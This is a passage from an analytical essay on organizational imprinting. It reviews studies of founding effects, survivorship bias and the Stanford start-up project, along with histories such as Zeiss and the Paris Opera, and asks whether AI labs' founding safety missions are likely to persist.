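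People chose whether to join the party, and those who joined may already have been warier of foreigners than those who didn't. It is harder to explain this way why the imprint weakened among founders with ties to officials, although founders who seek out officials may also be unusually pragmatic. If Marquis and Qiao are right, the person or body that created an imprint is best able to weaken it. At an AI lab, staff who would resist an investor's request to relax a safety rule might accept the same request from a founder.

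### How quickly founding effects fade

"Persistent" can mean five years or a hundred, so it helps to put the rate of fading in numbers. In the simplest version, an effect keeps a constant fraction *d* of its strength each year. If its size at founding is *E*, its size at age *a* is:

effect at age *a* = *E* × *d*^*a*

Suppose firms founded in a boom start out 20% larger than others, and a fraction *d* of that advantage remains after each year. If *d* is 0.95, they are still 12% larger after ten years, and the advantage takes between 13 and 14 years to halve. If *d* is 0.8, the advantage halves in about three years and is down to 2% after ten. If the imprint were permanent, *d* would be 1.

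Economists have the best data for estimating the effects of founding conditions because governments keep records on large numbers of firms. Geroski, Mata and Portugal studied new firms in Portugal in *Founding conditions and the survival of new firms* (2010). They estimated how long founding conditions affected firms' survival, allowing for the possibility that the effects faded over time. In most cases the effects persisted for several years with little weakening.

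Sedláček and Sterk, in *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle* (2017), also found that US firms founded in a weak economy together employ fewer people when they start, and still do years later. Most of the difference comes from the firms' average size rather than their number.

In their model, the state of the economy affects which kinds of business people start, and fewer of the firms founded in bad years have the potential to grow large. This is selection rather than imprinting, because the recession affects which firms are founded without having a lasting effect on any particular firm. Either process could explain differences between OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Their surroundings may have shaped them differently, or different people may have wanted to start a lab in those years.

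Some founding effects even grow. AcaWiki's *Organizational growth* summarizes a study of 102 American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985, of which 98 took part and 92 had sales data. Firms tended to grow faster if their founding teams were larger or had members who had worked together before. The founding team mattered more than later chief executives, and its effect increased over time. Compounding may explain part of that increase. If two firms start at the same size and one grows at a steady 20% a year while the other grows at a steady 15%, the first will be 24% larger after five years and 53% larger after ten.

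Other advantages can disappear quickly. *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal* notes that earlier research generally found that "bridging ties", the contacts that connect otherwise separate groups, decay fast and bring only short-term benefits. It then explores whether some last longer among law firms in Nashville.

The effects of founding conditions therefore do not fade at one general rate, and none of these figures can be applied to a founding purpose. Size and survival are easy to count, and a firm can stay large without anyone trying to keep it large. Whether a purpose lasts may depend more on particular events, such as a founder's departure, than on how many years have passed.

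### Age, period and founding cohort

An organization's age is the year it is studied minus the year it was founded. A researcher comparing organizations founded at different times therefore can't vary one of these three numbers while holding the other two constant.

For example, a researcher might score firms from 0 to 100 on how formal their rules are, and get these averages:

| Year founded | Score in 2010 | Score in 2020 |
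|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 30 | 40 |
| 1990 | 20 | 30 |
| 2000 | 10 | 20 |

One reading of the table is that firms gain one point for every year of age and that founding conditions had no effect. The firms founded in 1980 were 30 years old in 2010 and scored 30, and the rest of the table follows the same rule.

But the table fits a second reading equally well, in which age has no effect. Firms founded in 1980 started out with more formal rules than those founded in 1990, which started out with more than those founded in 2000. This is a founding effect of 10 points per decade. Then something, perhaps new regulation, added 10 points to every firm's score between 2010 and 2020.

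More data of the same type would not help. If *A* is age, *P* is the current year (the period) and *C* is the founding year (the cohort), then *A* − *P* + *C* is always zero. Suppose the score depends on all three in a straight line:

score = *αA* + *πP* + *γC*

Adding any number *k* to *α* and *γ*, and subtracting it from *π*, changes the score by *k*(*A* − *P* + *C*), which is zero. Infinitely many combinations of age, period and founding effects therefore fit the data equally well. To choose among them, the researcher has to make an assumption that can't be confirmed from the data, such as that age stops mattering after 20 years.

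Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic at the same age means comparing them in different periods. In December 2026, OpenAI is almost eleven years old and Anthropic is nearly six. An observer would therefore have to compare Anthropic today with OpenAI in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, when AI labs faced far less commercial pressure.

The better studies avoid the problem by comparing organizations that differ in something other than founding date. Two banks founded in 1920 in different states are the same age in any given year, so neither age nor period can explain why one makes more acquisitions. Marquis and Qiao could compare founders with and without a Communist background in the same year. Kriauciunas and Kale compared different firms and also different areas of activity within the same firms.

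Economic booms and recessions also help separate the effects of founding conditions from those of age. The two are hard to tell apart when conditions change steadily over time, but the economy rises and falls. If firms founded during the 1982 recession differ sharply from firms founded in 1984, two years of extra age is unlikely to explain the difference.

Comparing organizations founded in different places avoids confusing the effects of founding conditions with those of age, but the places also differ in other ways. In a study of Communist founders, whatever led them to join the party could also explain the result. Researchers have to argue case by case that such factors don't account for the result.

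### The organizations that did not survive

The other main weakness is that researchers can usually study only surviving organizations. If changing a core feature is dangerous, as Hannan and Freeman argued, organizations that never changed will be overrepresented among the survivors.

Suppose 100 firms start with a trait, and over the next twenty years 60 of them drop it and 40 keep it. Dropping it is risky, so only 15 of the 60 survive, compared with 30 of the 40 that kept it. A researcher who studies the 45 surviving firms after twenty years would find that 67% still have the founding trait, even though only 40% of the original firms kept it.

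The bias would reverse if the trait had become a burden. In that case, 45 of the 60 firms that dropped it might survive, but only 10 of the 40 that kept it. The researcher would then find the trait in 10 of the 55 surviving firms, or 18%, and conclude that founding traits hardly last.

Business failures can also create a difference between founding periods where none existed. Suppose half the firms founded in the 1990s were cautious with money, as were half of those founded ten years later. If a crash in 2001 put most of the careless firms in the older group out of business, the survivors would look unusually cautious next to the younger firms. A researcher might attribute that caution to founding conditions in the 1990s, even though the later crash caused the difference.

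The Lithuanian sample is highly vulnerable to survivorship bias. Every firm in it had lasted until at least 1998 and was still large enough to appear on a newspaper's list of leading companies. If the firms with the strongest socialist habits had already collapsed, the study would understate how much harm those habits did. The bank study is better because it includes all kinds of banks, but a bank founded in 1900 is in the data only if it survived until 1978. Similarly, a study of today's leading AI labs leaves out those that kept to a cautious founding purpose and never became large.

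Statistical corrections can help if researchers know enough about why organizations fail. A more reliable approach is to follow every organization from its founding and keep the failures in the data, as Geroski, Mata and Portugal did with Portuguese firms. But official records of this kind seldom cover what the founders believed, so researchers have to ask them.

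## Following start-ups from their founding: the Stanford study

In 1994, James Baron, Michael Hannan, M. Diane Burton and other sociologists at Stanford University began interviewing founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They asked the founders how they had meant to run their firms, asked each firm's current chief executive a parallel question, and then followed the firms through public records until June 2001. Earlier scholars had mostly inferred founders' ideas from what their organizations later looked like.

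The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. They had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the researchers approached 376 firms in the first rounds and 173 agreed to take part, typically when they were about six years old. Later additions brought the total to 186. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the project deliberately over-sampled larger and younger firms, so its averages don't describe Silicon Valley as a whole.

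### Five blueprints

The interviewers asked each founder whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when they started the company. A *blueprint* here means a founder's idea of how people should be hired, bound to the firm and supervised. The answers differed on three dimensions:

- **Attachment**, or what keeps employees at the firm: love (a family-like bond with the company), interesting work, or money.
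- **Selection**, or whom the firm hires: people with the skills for an immediate task, people with long-term potential, or people who fit the culture.
- **Control**, or how the firm coordinates work: through peers and a shared culture, professional norms, formal procedures, or the boss's direct oversight.

Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control make 36 combinations, but just over half of the founders chose one of five. The table shows how many founders and how many current chief executives had each blueprint in the 156 firms where the researchers could classify both.

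| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 37 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 7 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 26 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 5 |
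| Any other combination | – | – | – | 70 | 71 |

As Stinchcombe would have expected, founders borrowed these ideas from places they knew. The star blueprint resembles academic science, and about 42% of the firms in medical technology or research started with it or a close variant, compared with under 2% of other firms. The commitment blueprint drew on the reputation of Hewlett-Packard, an older Silicon Valley company famous for treating its staff like a family.

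The researchers derived the categories from the interviews. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) analyzed the first 100 firms and found four types, including one they called the "factory" model. Two researchers coded each interview, and they defaulted to the engineering model's combination of work, skills and peer control unless a founder clearly put something else first. The engineering group therefore includes founders with no strong views, whereas the commitment group includes only founders who were explicit about both love and fit.

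### How many firms kept their blueprint

In the project's main paper on change and survival, Hannan and colleagues (2006) placed the founder and the chief executive in the same row of the table for 94 of the 156 firms, or 60%. About 46 firms would have matched by chance, so founders' ideas carried over to some extent.

But the same paper reports that 49% of firms changed their blueprint, more than the 40% implied by the first figure. The two figures seem to count different things. The founder and chief executive were in different rows in 62 firms, but the researchers coded 75 firms as changed. This suggests that about 13 more moved from one uncommon combination to another within the bottom row. For example, a founder might have relied on money, potential and direct oversight, and a later chief executive on love, skills and formal procedures. Both combinations are classed as "other", though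 they have nothing in common. The count of 75 is the better measure of change, and it means only about half of these young firms still had their founder's blueprint.

Many of the firms that changed blueprint moved towards formal procedures. Eight founders had a bureaucratic blueprint, compared with 26 chief executives. Twelve of the firms that switched to it had started with an engineering blueprint, and eight came from the bottom row of the table. None of the commitment firms became a bureaucracy.

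Firms were much more likely to keep their blueprint when a founder was still in charge. In *Labor Pains*, 64% of firms with a founder as chief executive had kept it on all three dimensions, compared with 24% of firms led by someone else. Part of this gap may come from the method, because in a founder-led firm the same person could have answered both questions.

The gap also doesn't show that a founder's departure causes change, since boards often replace a founder because they want the firm to change. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* avoids this problem by studying firms whose founders died prematurely, since those losses were unrelated to any plan. Its sample of thousands of firms comes from US government records, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. Start-ups were less likely to change after losing a founder, especially if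 the founder died during a recession. This may be because founders are unusually good at assembling the resources that a big change requires.

The two findings suggest that losing a founder does not by itself erase an imprint, and that a successor told to do things differently is more likely to erase it. They also suggest that founders who stay can preserve a founding purpose or change it more easily than anyone else could. The fact that Anthropic's seven founders have stayed is therefore weaker reassurance about its safety mission than it may seem.

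### What happened to the firms that changed

Hannan and colleagues counted only failures that occurred after they had first sampled a firm. A firm failed if it closed, could no longer be traced, or sold itself in what business reporters described as a failure. Of the 154 firms with usable data, 28 failed.

The researchers then estimated how each feature of a firm affected its hazard of failure. Their equation has this form:

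hazard = e^(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature of the firm, and each *b* measures that feature's effect. One *x* is 1 for a firm that changed its blueprint but did not hire an outside chief executive, and 0 for a firm that did neither. Its estimated coefficient *b* is 1.18. If two such firms are otherwise identical, dividing the first one's hazard by the second's cancels everything they share and leaves e^1.18, so the hazard is about 3.25 times as high for the firm that changed its blueprint.

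A failure rate can triple and still be low. If firms that kept their blueprint had a 2% chance of failing each year, about 10% of them would be gone after five years. At 3.25 times that rate, or 6.5% a year, about 29% would be gone.

Hannan and colleagues compared three groups of firms with the 63 that had made neither change:

| What changed before sampling | Firms | Hazard of failure | Monthly growth in market value |
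|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times as high | 5% lower |
| Blueprint and an outside chief executive | 42 | 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times as high (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |

Neither kind of change significantly affected whether a firm went public. The last column covers only the 42 firms that went public after the researchers had sampled them. Investors valued these firms about equally on their first day of trading, whether or not they had changed their blueprint, and the difference emerged over the following months.

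Hannan and colleagues compounded the 5% a month over three years and calculated that a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth about 5.8 times as much as one that had changed (1.05 to the 36th power). The Stanford business school's account of the study, Rigoglioso (2007), reported this as valuations "nearly six times lower". The calculation assumes that the gap between two firms never closes by itself, but in the fitted equation about 2% of the gap, measured in logarithms, closes each month. Including this lowers the ratio to about 3.6, which is still very large.

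The threefold estimate for failure is also imprecise, so its direction is more believable than its size. The reported test statistic implies a 95% range of about 1.2 to 9 times the hazard. The equation estimates 21 separate effects from just 28 failures, whereas a common rule of thumb is to have about ten failures per effect.

The finding about outside chief executives is weaker still. Hannan and colleagues concluded that changing the blueprint destabilizes a firm more than hiring an outsider does. But only 18 firms had hired an outsider and kept the blueprint, and the estimate for them is consistent with a hazard anywhere from about a sixth of the normal level to almost five times that level. Other research is more favorable to new leaders. *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* found that replacement chief executives improved start-ups' performance, and that outsiders improved it more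 than insiders. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a study of the Stanford firms by Beckman, Burton and O'Reilly found that firms were more likely to go public if they added senior managers, or even if they lost their founder. The safest reading is that a firm can often replace its leader without harm, though this helps its mission only if the new leader keeps that mission.

### Why people left

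Staff turnover is one explanation for the damage. *Labor Pains* drew on 101 firms that reported how many employees had left each year between 1991 and 1995, an average of 13% a year. In the simplest version of the analysis, the square root of a firm's turnover is 2.594 plus 0.66 for each dimension of the blueprint that changed. Predicted annual turnover is therefore 2.594², or about 7%, with no changes and (2.594 + 1.98)², or about 21%, with all three dimensions changed. (The article gives the difference as only 3.9 points because it squares the 1.98 without first adding the baseline.) The effect remained strong after Baron and colleagues controlled for age, size, funding and changes of chief executive.

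The effect also depended on which blueprint a firm abandoned and which it adopted. Leaving the star or commitment blueprint seemed to disrupt firms most. Adopting a bureaucratic blueprint also raised turnover, yet firms that had been bureaucratic from the start lost no more people than firms with any other stable blueprint. Engineers who knowingly joined a bureaucratic firm seem not to have minded, despite Silicon Valley engineers' supposed hatred of bureaucracy. People apparently left because the change broke the understanding on which they had joined. However, some of these comparisons rest on one or two firms, and the researchers couldn't tell exactly when a blueprint had changed, so in some firms high turnover may have come first and prompted the change.

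The effect may also depend on who changes the blueprint. Among listed firms, growth in market value suffered slightly more when existing leaders made the change than when it coincided with an outsider's arrival. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made a promise break it. This conflicts with the idea, supported by the Chinese evidence, that whoever created an imprint can most easily undo it. Both could be true if staff follow a founder's new direction but trust the founder less afterwards. The difference between 5% and 3% is too small to settle whether it matters who makes the change.

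### The firms that never failed

The project's most famous result is that no firm founded on the commitment blueprint failed, though this is based on very few firms. The result appeals to people who hope a company can be both principled and successful.

Only 11 of the 156 founders had a commitment blueprint. At the sample's average failure rate, 28 in 154, two of those 11 firms would be expected to fail. The chance that all 11 would survive anyway is:

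(126/154)^11 ≈ 0.11

So a group of 11 ordinary firms would have no failures about one time in nine. Eleven survivors out of 11 are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 24%, which is higher than the average failure rate for the whole sample. The published table gives a very large test statistic for the commitment effect, −22.5, but this is a by-product of estimating a rate of zero and doesn't measure how strong the evidence is.

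There are other reasons for caution. The project could include only firms that were still alive when the researchers drew up their lists, so a commitment firm that collapsed in its second year would not appear. Four of the 11 survived even though they had changed their blueprint by the time of the interviews, so keeping the founder's blueprint can't be the whole explanation for survival. The coding rules also meant that commitment founders had thought explicitly about how to treat employees, and they may have planned other things carefully as well.

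The evidence on stock market listings is better because it rests on actual listings, whereas the estimate for failures rests on their absence. Firms founded on the commitment blueprint reached a listing at about three times the rate of engineering firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* reported this result when it called the commitment model "the winner". After listing, though, firms founded on the star blueprint grew fastest in value. Commitment firms grew slightly more slowly than engineering firms, but the difference was not significant.

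Summaries of the project also made the other blueprints look worse than the data do. Rigoglioso reported that bureaucratic and autocratic firms had the highest failure rates. In the 2006 estimates, the hazard of failure was somewhat lower for firms with bureaucratic founders than for engineering firms, and higher for firms with autocratic founders, but neither difference was statistically significant.

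### Memory and hidden causes

All of this depends on founders correctly remembering what they had intended, often years earlier. A founder whose company had adopted many procedures might come to believe that they were part of the original plan.

The researchers' best answer comes from a separate measure, the number of managers and administrators each firm had when they visited. The founder's recollected blueprint strongly predicted this number, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not predict it at all. If people were fitting their stories to the company around them, the chief executive's description of the present should have been the better predictor. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive, which people don't usually do when they are revising the past to make it neater. This is a good reply, though a chief executive may have been describing reforms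 that hadn't taken effect yet. Baron and colleagues called their findings "suggestive, not definitive".

The result about managers is probably the project's strongest evidence of imprinting, because founders' early assumptions were still visible in a firm's structure after the person now in charge had come to think differently. *The Road Taken* similarly found that, among the first 100 firms, the founder's model affected which personnel policies a company adopted and when, and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager. For an AI lab, this suggests that decisions made in its first few years may be a better guide to how the lab works than an executive's current statements about safety.

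It is harder to rule out that a company's existing troubles caused both the change in how it treated its staff and its later failure. The researchers had measured blueprints before the failures occurred, so failure itself could not have caused the change, but the trouble that led to the failure could have. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often made such changes to cut costs, and interviews suggested that some had acted under pressure from investors during a financial crunch.

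Hannan and colleagues offer several replies. Of the variables they measured, only industry, revenue and age helped predict which firms would change their blueprint, and they had already controlled for those. In the earlier turnover data, controlling for layoffs, legal trouble and changes of executive did not weaken the effect. And if a changed blueprint were only a sign of a weak company, investors should have noticed and paid less for its shares on the first day of trading, but they did not.

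The point about investors is clever, but it covers only 42 firms, all healthy enough to go public. The other replies depend on measuring which firms were in trouble, which the researchers often couldn't do well. Most of the firms were private for part of the study, and revenue figures were missing for almost a third of the monthly records. Changing a blueprint may well harm a firm, and firms in trouble may also be more likely to change one. In that case, the true effect of a change would be smaller than a tripling.

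### Jobs, managers and lines of business

Imprints can also attach to a single job. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), Burton and Christine Beckman studied senior positions in the Stanford firms, such as head of marketing or finance. The first person to hold a position shaped what colleagues expected of it, even if that person wasn't a founder or didn't stay long. When the first holder had an unusual background for the role, successors tended to leave sooner, apparently because the job had formed around someone hard to replace.

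The same applies to whole management teams. In *Founding the Future*, Beckman and Burton report that the founding team's experience and the functions a firm set up at the start predicted the backgrounds of its later top managers and the functions it later had. An AI lab that makes somebody responsible for safety in its first year, with a staff and a say over releases, may affect who holds that job ten years later. A lab that adds the position later would have to fit it around established jobs.

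A young company's line of business lasts much better than its managers do. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock market listing and, where possible, to an annual report about three years later. Only one changed its core line of business. But only 72% of the chief executives at the listing had held the job at the time of the business plan, and only 44% of those at the annual report had. About half of the next four most senior managers were the same at the listing, and about a quarter at the annual report.

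Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, at the margin, investors should favor the business idea (the horse) over the managers (the jockey). They repeated part of the analysis with all the non-financial start-ups that went public in 2004 and found that 7.5% had changed their line of business.

The stability may be partly due to when the study began. The median company was almost two years old at the time of its business plan, and may have dropped its first idea before then. Kaplan and colleagues contrast their firms with a study by Amar Bhidé of 100 fast-growing companies, many of which had adjusted their original concept. All 50 companies also went public, so the study leaves out any that changed direction and collapsed.

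Patents, equipment and customers also help keep a company in its line of business after managers leave, but they don't preserve its way of treating people in the same way. Companies in the study with more of these assets replaced more of their managers. Few companies give up a product that is selling, so the fact that 49 companies kept their business doesn't show that founding ideas in general are durable.

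### From employment practices to missions

A safety mission resembles a blueprint in that founders set both down early, use them to attract staff and may find them a burden later. If a lab recruits people by promising to put safety first, the turnover findings suggest that breaking the promise would drive some of them away, especially those who joined earliest.

But employees can see when a company starts hiring differently or supervising them more closely. They may not notice when it relaxes a safety rule, which may involve only a few dozen people and a document that most staff never read. Leaders can also relax the rule in small steps, as in mission drift. A quiet retreat from a mission therefore might not bring the penalties that followed a change of blueprint, and without them leaders have less reason to avoid it.

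A strong culture does not necessarily protect a company's purpose either. The commitment blueprint binds people to the company and to one another, but the project did not cover what they thought the company was for. Selznick's work suggests that this kind of loyalty may protect the company rather than its purpose.

The shift towards bureaucracy is similarly ambiguous. A growing lab that replaces informal trust with written procedures has changed its blueprint and will probably lose some early staff as a result. But if the procedures include safety tests that no manager can skip, the same change could make the mission harder to abandon.

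The Stanford firms were also far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic and faced much less commercial pressure. In the project's turnover data, the median firm had about 40 employees, few enough for a founder to know everyone, and most of the firms were less than ten years old when the study began. Most importantly, the researchers recorded failures, listings, revenue and market value, but not whether a firm ever turned down money for the sake of a purpose. The study can show that a founder's assumptions about people often outlast the founder's time in charge, but without a record of such choices it can't show how firmly a company holds to its mission.

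## Histories of single organizations and of founders who leave to start new ones

The history of a single organization can supply some of what the Stanford records lack. Letters, minutes and memoirs may show which features a founder chose, which alternatives they rejected, and what later managers did to preserve those features. A comparison of thousands of banks shows only that a founding condition and a later feature tend to go together, but it takes more than one history to show how common a pattern is.

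### The Paris Opera

On June 28, 1669, Louis XIV gave the poet Pierre Perrin permission to found an "Academy" that would perform operas in public. The sociologist Victoria Johnson studied this founding in a 2007 article and later in a book, *Backstage at the Revolution*.

Perrin built the organization from existing models. The king's letters patent, which the Paris Opera has published, allowed him to stage works in French verse "similar to those of Italy", so the art form was Italian. The legal form came from the royal academies, which the crown also used for painting, literature and the sciences. The audience came from the public theater. According to a Times Higher Education review of the book *Backstage at the Revolution*, no other organization combined a royal academy holding a monopoly with a public theater.

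The crown had its own reason to agree, since it wanted its academies to set official models that glorified the king and spread French culture, as Early Music America's *The Hothouse Origins of French Opera* explains. In *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) generalize from Johnson's article that people with power over an organization's founding help decide which elements of its surroundings go into it.

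Perrin had permission for twelve years but lasted less than three. He staged the first opera, *Pomone*, in March 1671, fell out with his associates and went to prison for debt, according to the Paris Opera's history. In March 1672 he transferred his rights to the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully, and the company became the Royal Academy of Music. *Monopole de l'art, art du monopole* describes its exclusive rights to stage opera and ballet throughout France. Johnson traces two features of this early period, privilege and luxury, through the following century.

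French revolutionary officials protected the Opera, a royal institution known for its extravagance, even though they had set out to abolish privilege. Johnson attributes this to the identity the Opera acquired at its founding as a uniquely privileged icon of French culture, according to the University of Chicago Press's summary. Under Napoleon, the Opera regained most of its pre-1789 privileges, according to Ravel's *Review of Backstage at the Revolution*.

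Perrin was gone almost at once, so this is good evidence that a founder's design can outlast the founder, but weaker evidence that the design lasted because of tradition or belief. If officials saved the Opera because it brought their city prestige, its luxury was still useful to them. Its monopoly also protected it from rivals for more than a century, so weak competition may explain part of its survival.

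The historians Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken also criticized Johnson for applying modern ideas such as "stakeholder power" to the seventeenth century, where their meaning is doubtful. Favero and colleagues trace the problem to Stinchcombe's theory, which treats the past as a fixed set of conditions. They would rather study how each generation reinterprets an organization's origins. The revolutionary officials fit this approach quite well, because a king had created the institution for his own glory and they could defend it as a national treasure.

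### How Zeiss kept its founders' methods

*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* used more than 300 internal documents from the archives of Zeiss, a German optics firm, to follow the firm from 1846 to 1990. The documents give a closer view of the work an organization does to keep a feature.

Carl Zeiss wanted to build microscopes very precisely and to design them by calculation. These were ideas about how to make a product, whereas the blueprints of the Stanford founders were plans for organizing people. The mathematician Zeiss hired to work out the theory behind the calculations had made no progress when he died in 1854, and the problem remained unsolved until the physicist Ernst Abbe solved it in 1872. Someone surveying the firm in 1860 would have found no trace of design by calculation, though Zeiss had been pursuing it for ten years.

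Abbe and Zeiss turned these ideas into lasting features in four ways, the first of which was through early decisions. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, and they had to divide up work that one craftsman had done alone. They separated development from manufacturing and created specialist jobs in calculation, drawing and measurement. Later managers kept subdividing the work along the same lines.

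They also taught people directly. Abbe questioned one new employee for two hours a day for two years, until he was convinced the man would handle business as Abbe himself would. Zeiss could be harsher. When he was dissatisfied with some microscope stands, he smashed them with a hammer in front of the worker who had made them, and the worker then left the firm.

Abbe worked on lens calculations, factory organization and sales all at once, and his successors copied him, which he may not have intended. Managers at Zeiss still had unusually broad jobs in 1945, and the West German firm kept those jobs broad after the war.

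In 1891 Abbe transferred the firm to a foundation, and he then wrote its statutes, which ran to 122 paragraphs. They required at least one scientist on the management board and barred the firm from unrelated industries, even as an investor. Abbe had by then been designing microscopes by calculation for two decades, and he described the rules as making permanent what people at the firm already did. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, wrote down their missions before they had products, so their founding documents record intentions rather than established practice.

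At the end of the Second World War, the firm lost its patent documents and technical drawings, and the US Army moved 77 of its most important staff west before Soviet forces took over Jena, the firm's home city. Two firms emerged, one in each Germany, and managers at both set up calculation offices and measurement units like the old ones. Four decades after the split, the two firms were still patenting in much the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93 across technology classes.

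East Germany had suspended the foundation's statutes in 1948, so legal force can't fully explain the similarity. The study's explanation is that people at Zeiss felt obliged to follow Abbe's rules. In 1933, managers protested against a Nazi order to change the statutes, although a local party leader had threatened them with a concentration camp. They still had to accept some changes, which the firm reversed after the war. In 1947, employees in Jena petitioned to keep the foundation and helped block a first attempt at nationalization, but the East German state took over the Jena firm in 1948.

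The patent figures are weak evidence about values, because both firms began with the same expertise and the same line of business. Zeiss's attitude to precision is more relevant, because it sometimes cost the firm money. Zeiss paid much higher wages than other optical workshops to get the most skilled workers, and Abbe insisted on precision even when military customers would have preferred cheaper instruments that were easier to carry. But Zeiss was famous for precision, so lowering the standard might have cost more in the long run than keeping it. A safety mission lacks this commercial advantage if customers can't tell a careful lab from a careless one.

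### A supermarket without its founders

At Zeiss, a powerful second leader carried on the first one's work. The People's Supermarket, a food cooperative in London, had no such successor. It opened in 2010, and all three of its founders left within about a year. For *Doing Good while Making Profit* (De Cuyper, 2016), one of the researchers volunteered there for a year, usually for two half-days a week, and interviewed 24 people.

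The founders took their model from the Park Slope Food Coop in Brooklyn, which sells only to its members. They opened their shop to everyone, partly because British funders cared about social inclusion. They disagreed about its purpose. One wanted to change politics, another to bring healthy food to the neighborhood, and the third to prove that such a business could succeed on an ordinary shopping street.

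This vagueness helped the purpose survive. The shop attracted people who cared about community, cooperative ownership or food waste, and each could believe that their own cause was the shop's purpose. They argued for their views at monthly meetings, voted on policy and designed the displays. Some of their interests became part of the shop's routine.

The purpose was also easier to reinterpret because it was vague. Members argued repeatedly about whether a social venture should sell cigarettes. A former chairman said that they hadn't wanted to sell things that cause cancer, but that a convenience store needed tobacco and alcohol to stay in business. The supermarket kept its identity as a social venture but gave up something some members thought that identity required. In terms of inertia theory, its mission hadn't changed, but a member who had joined for the ethics could fairly call this mission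 drift.

*Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020), the final version of the research, gives more weight to new leaders and outside pressures than the thesis did. In this account, members reinforce the original imprint from below. The venture then takes on further imprints through processes the researchers call "reforming" and "coupling". The result is a "sedimented imprint", in which later layers settle on the first one. The original layer remains, but its function and the way it shows both change.

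It is a useful description of how a young organization changes, though it makes persistence hard to disprove. If an imprint can change both its function and its appearance and still count as the same imprint, a researcher needs to say in advance what would count as its disappearance. This matters most when the imprint is a purpose, because a mission that serves a new function may be a new mission. The two versions of the research also explain the same venture differently, which shows how much room for interpretation an ethnography leaves. The researcher arrived more than two years after the founders had gone, so the account of the early period depends on documents and memories.

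Leaders can also deliberately rearrange these layers of imprints. In *Managing history*, Sinha, Jaskiewicz and colleagues started from the idea that organizations carry several overlapping imprints, and found that people use stories about the past to change how far each one reaches. De Cuyper and colleagues similarly observed that founders made changes more acceptable by linking them to the original imprint. An AI company that presents a new policy as fulfilling its mission may be doing the same, but its wording doesn't show whether the policy is a departure.

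### Cases chosen because something lasted

All three organizations were already known to have lasted when they were studied, which is a problem for the evidence. Johnson chose an opera house famous for surviving a revolution. The Zeiss study listed persistence among its criteria for choosing a firm and called Zeiss an "extreme case". The supermarket had already outlasted its founders when the research began.

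Studying an extreme case is a sensible way to learn how a founder's influence can last. But it can't show how often that influence lasts, or whether founders whose influence faded used the same methods. Plenty of founders have taught their staff personally, set an example and written rules, and many of their firms have surely disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

Researchers may also choose the feature after seeing which ones lasted. Suppose a firm starts with ten distinctive features, and each has a 5% chance of lasting a century for reasons unrelated to the founder. The chance that at least one of them lasts is:

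1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A historian looking back over a hundred years would therefore find a "lasting imprint" in 40% of such firms, even if founders had no special influence. The Zeiss study is open to this objection because it searched the documents for important features that had persisted.

A history is more convincing when it follows features that faded as well as those that lasted. At Zeiss, each product department ran its own research. This arrangement weakened slowly from about 1911, although the West German firm kept much of it until 1966. For a company that still exists, an observer can do better by listing its founding commitments from documents of the time and checking each one, including those nobody mentions any more.

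### What founders carry from one employer to the next

An imprint can also outlive the organization in which it began, if people take it with them when they leave. Researchers who study this call the founder's old employer the parent and the new firm the offspring. One parent can have many offspring, so these studies can compare inheritance across many firms without having to start from a famous survivor.

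Damon Phillips drew up such a tree for law firms in Silicon Valley. In a 2002 article, he used data from 1946 to 1996 to study how the link between parent and offspring affected firms' chances of survival. In a second article, in 2005, he examined whether women's position in a parent firm carried over to its offspring. Founders from firms where women had long held leading positions were more likely to promote women to prominent posts, while those from firms where women had mostly been subordinates were less likely to.

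Founders have many opportunities to pass on such habits. *Imprints at Work* (Wiersma, 2021) points out that leaders decide whom to hire, promote and personally mentor. They can pass on a habit through these decisions without meaning to. A partner who has only ever seen women in junior posts, for example, may find that arrangement normal.

Phillips studied one profession in one region, so differences between industries or cities can't explain the pattern, but the type of legal work might. If women reach the top more often in family law than in corporate law, and founders stay in their specialty, parent and offspring firms will look alike even if the founder copies nothing. Lawyers who are comfortable working under women may also choose firms where women lead. The resemblance would then come from attitudes the founder held before joining the parent firm.

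Lee and Battilana, who collected data on more than 700 founders of social ventures, argue that founders bring habits of thought from earlier workplaces even when those habits don't fit the usual template for the new venture.

A founder who spent years in a distinctive and coherent workplace probably has more to carry over than one who passed through an ordinary workplace. But a founder who left after a quarrel may reverse whatever the quarrel was about, while still tending to copy everything else. A lab started by people who had left another lab, as Anthropic was, could therefore be very different from it on one issue and much the same in how it hires, raises money or runs experiments.

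The feature that sets the new firm apart may then become its most rigid one. The Zeiss study cites research by Tiona Zuzul and Mary Tripsas on founders who saw themselves as revolutionaries. These founders rejected changes that might have helped their start-ups because the changes seemed to make the start-ups less novel.

### Measuring a shared culture from text

Culture is harder to measure than the number of women partners. *Cultural Spawning*, an article on founders who bring an organizational culture to their start-ups, uses text to measure culture.

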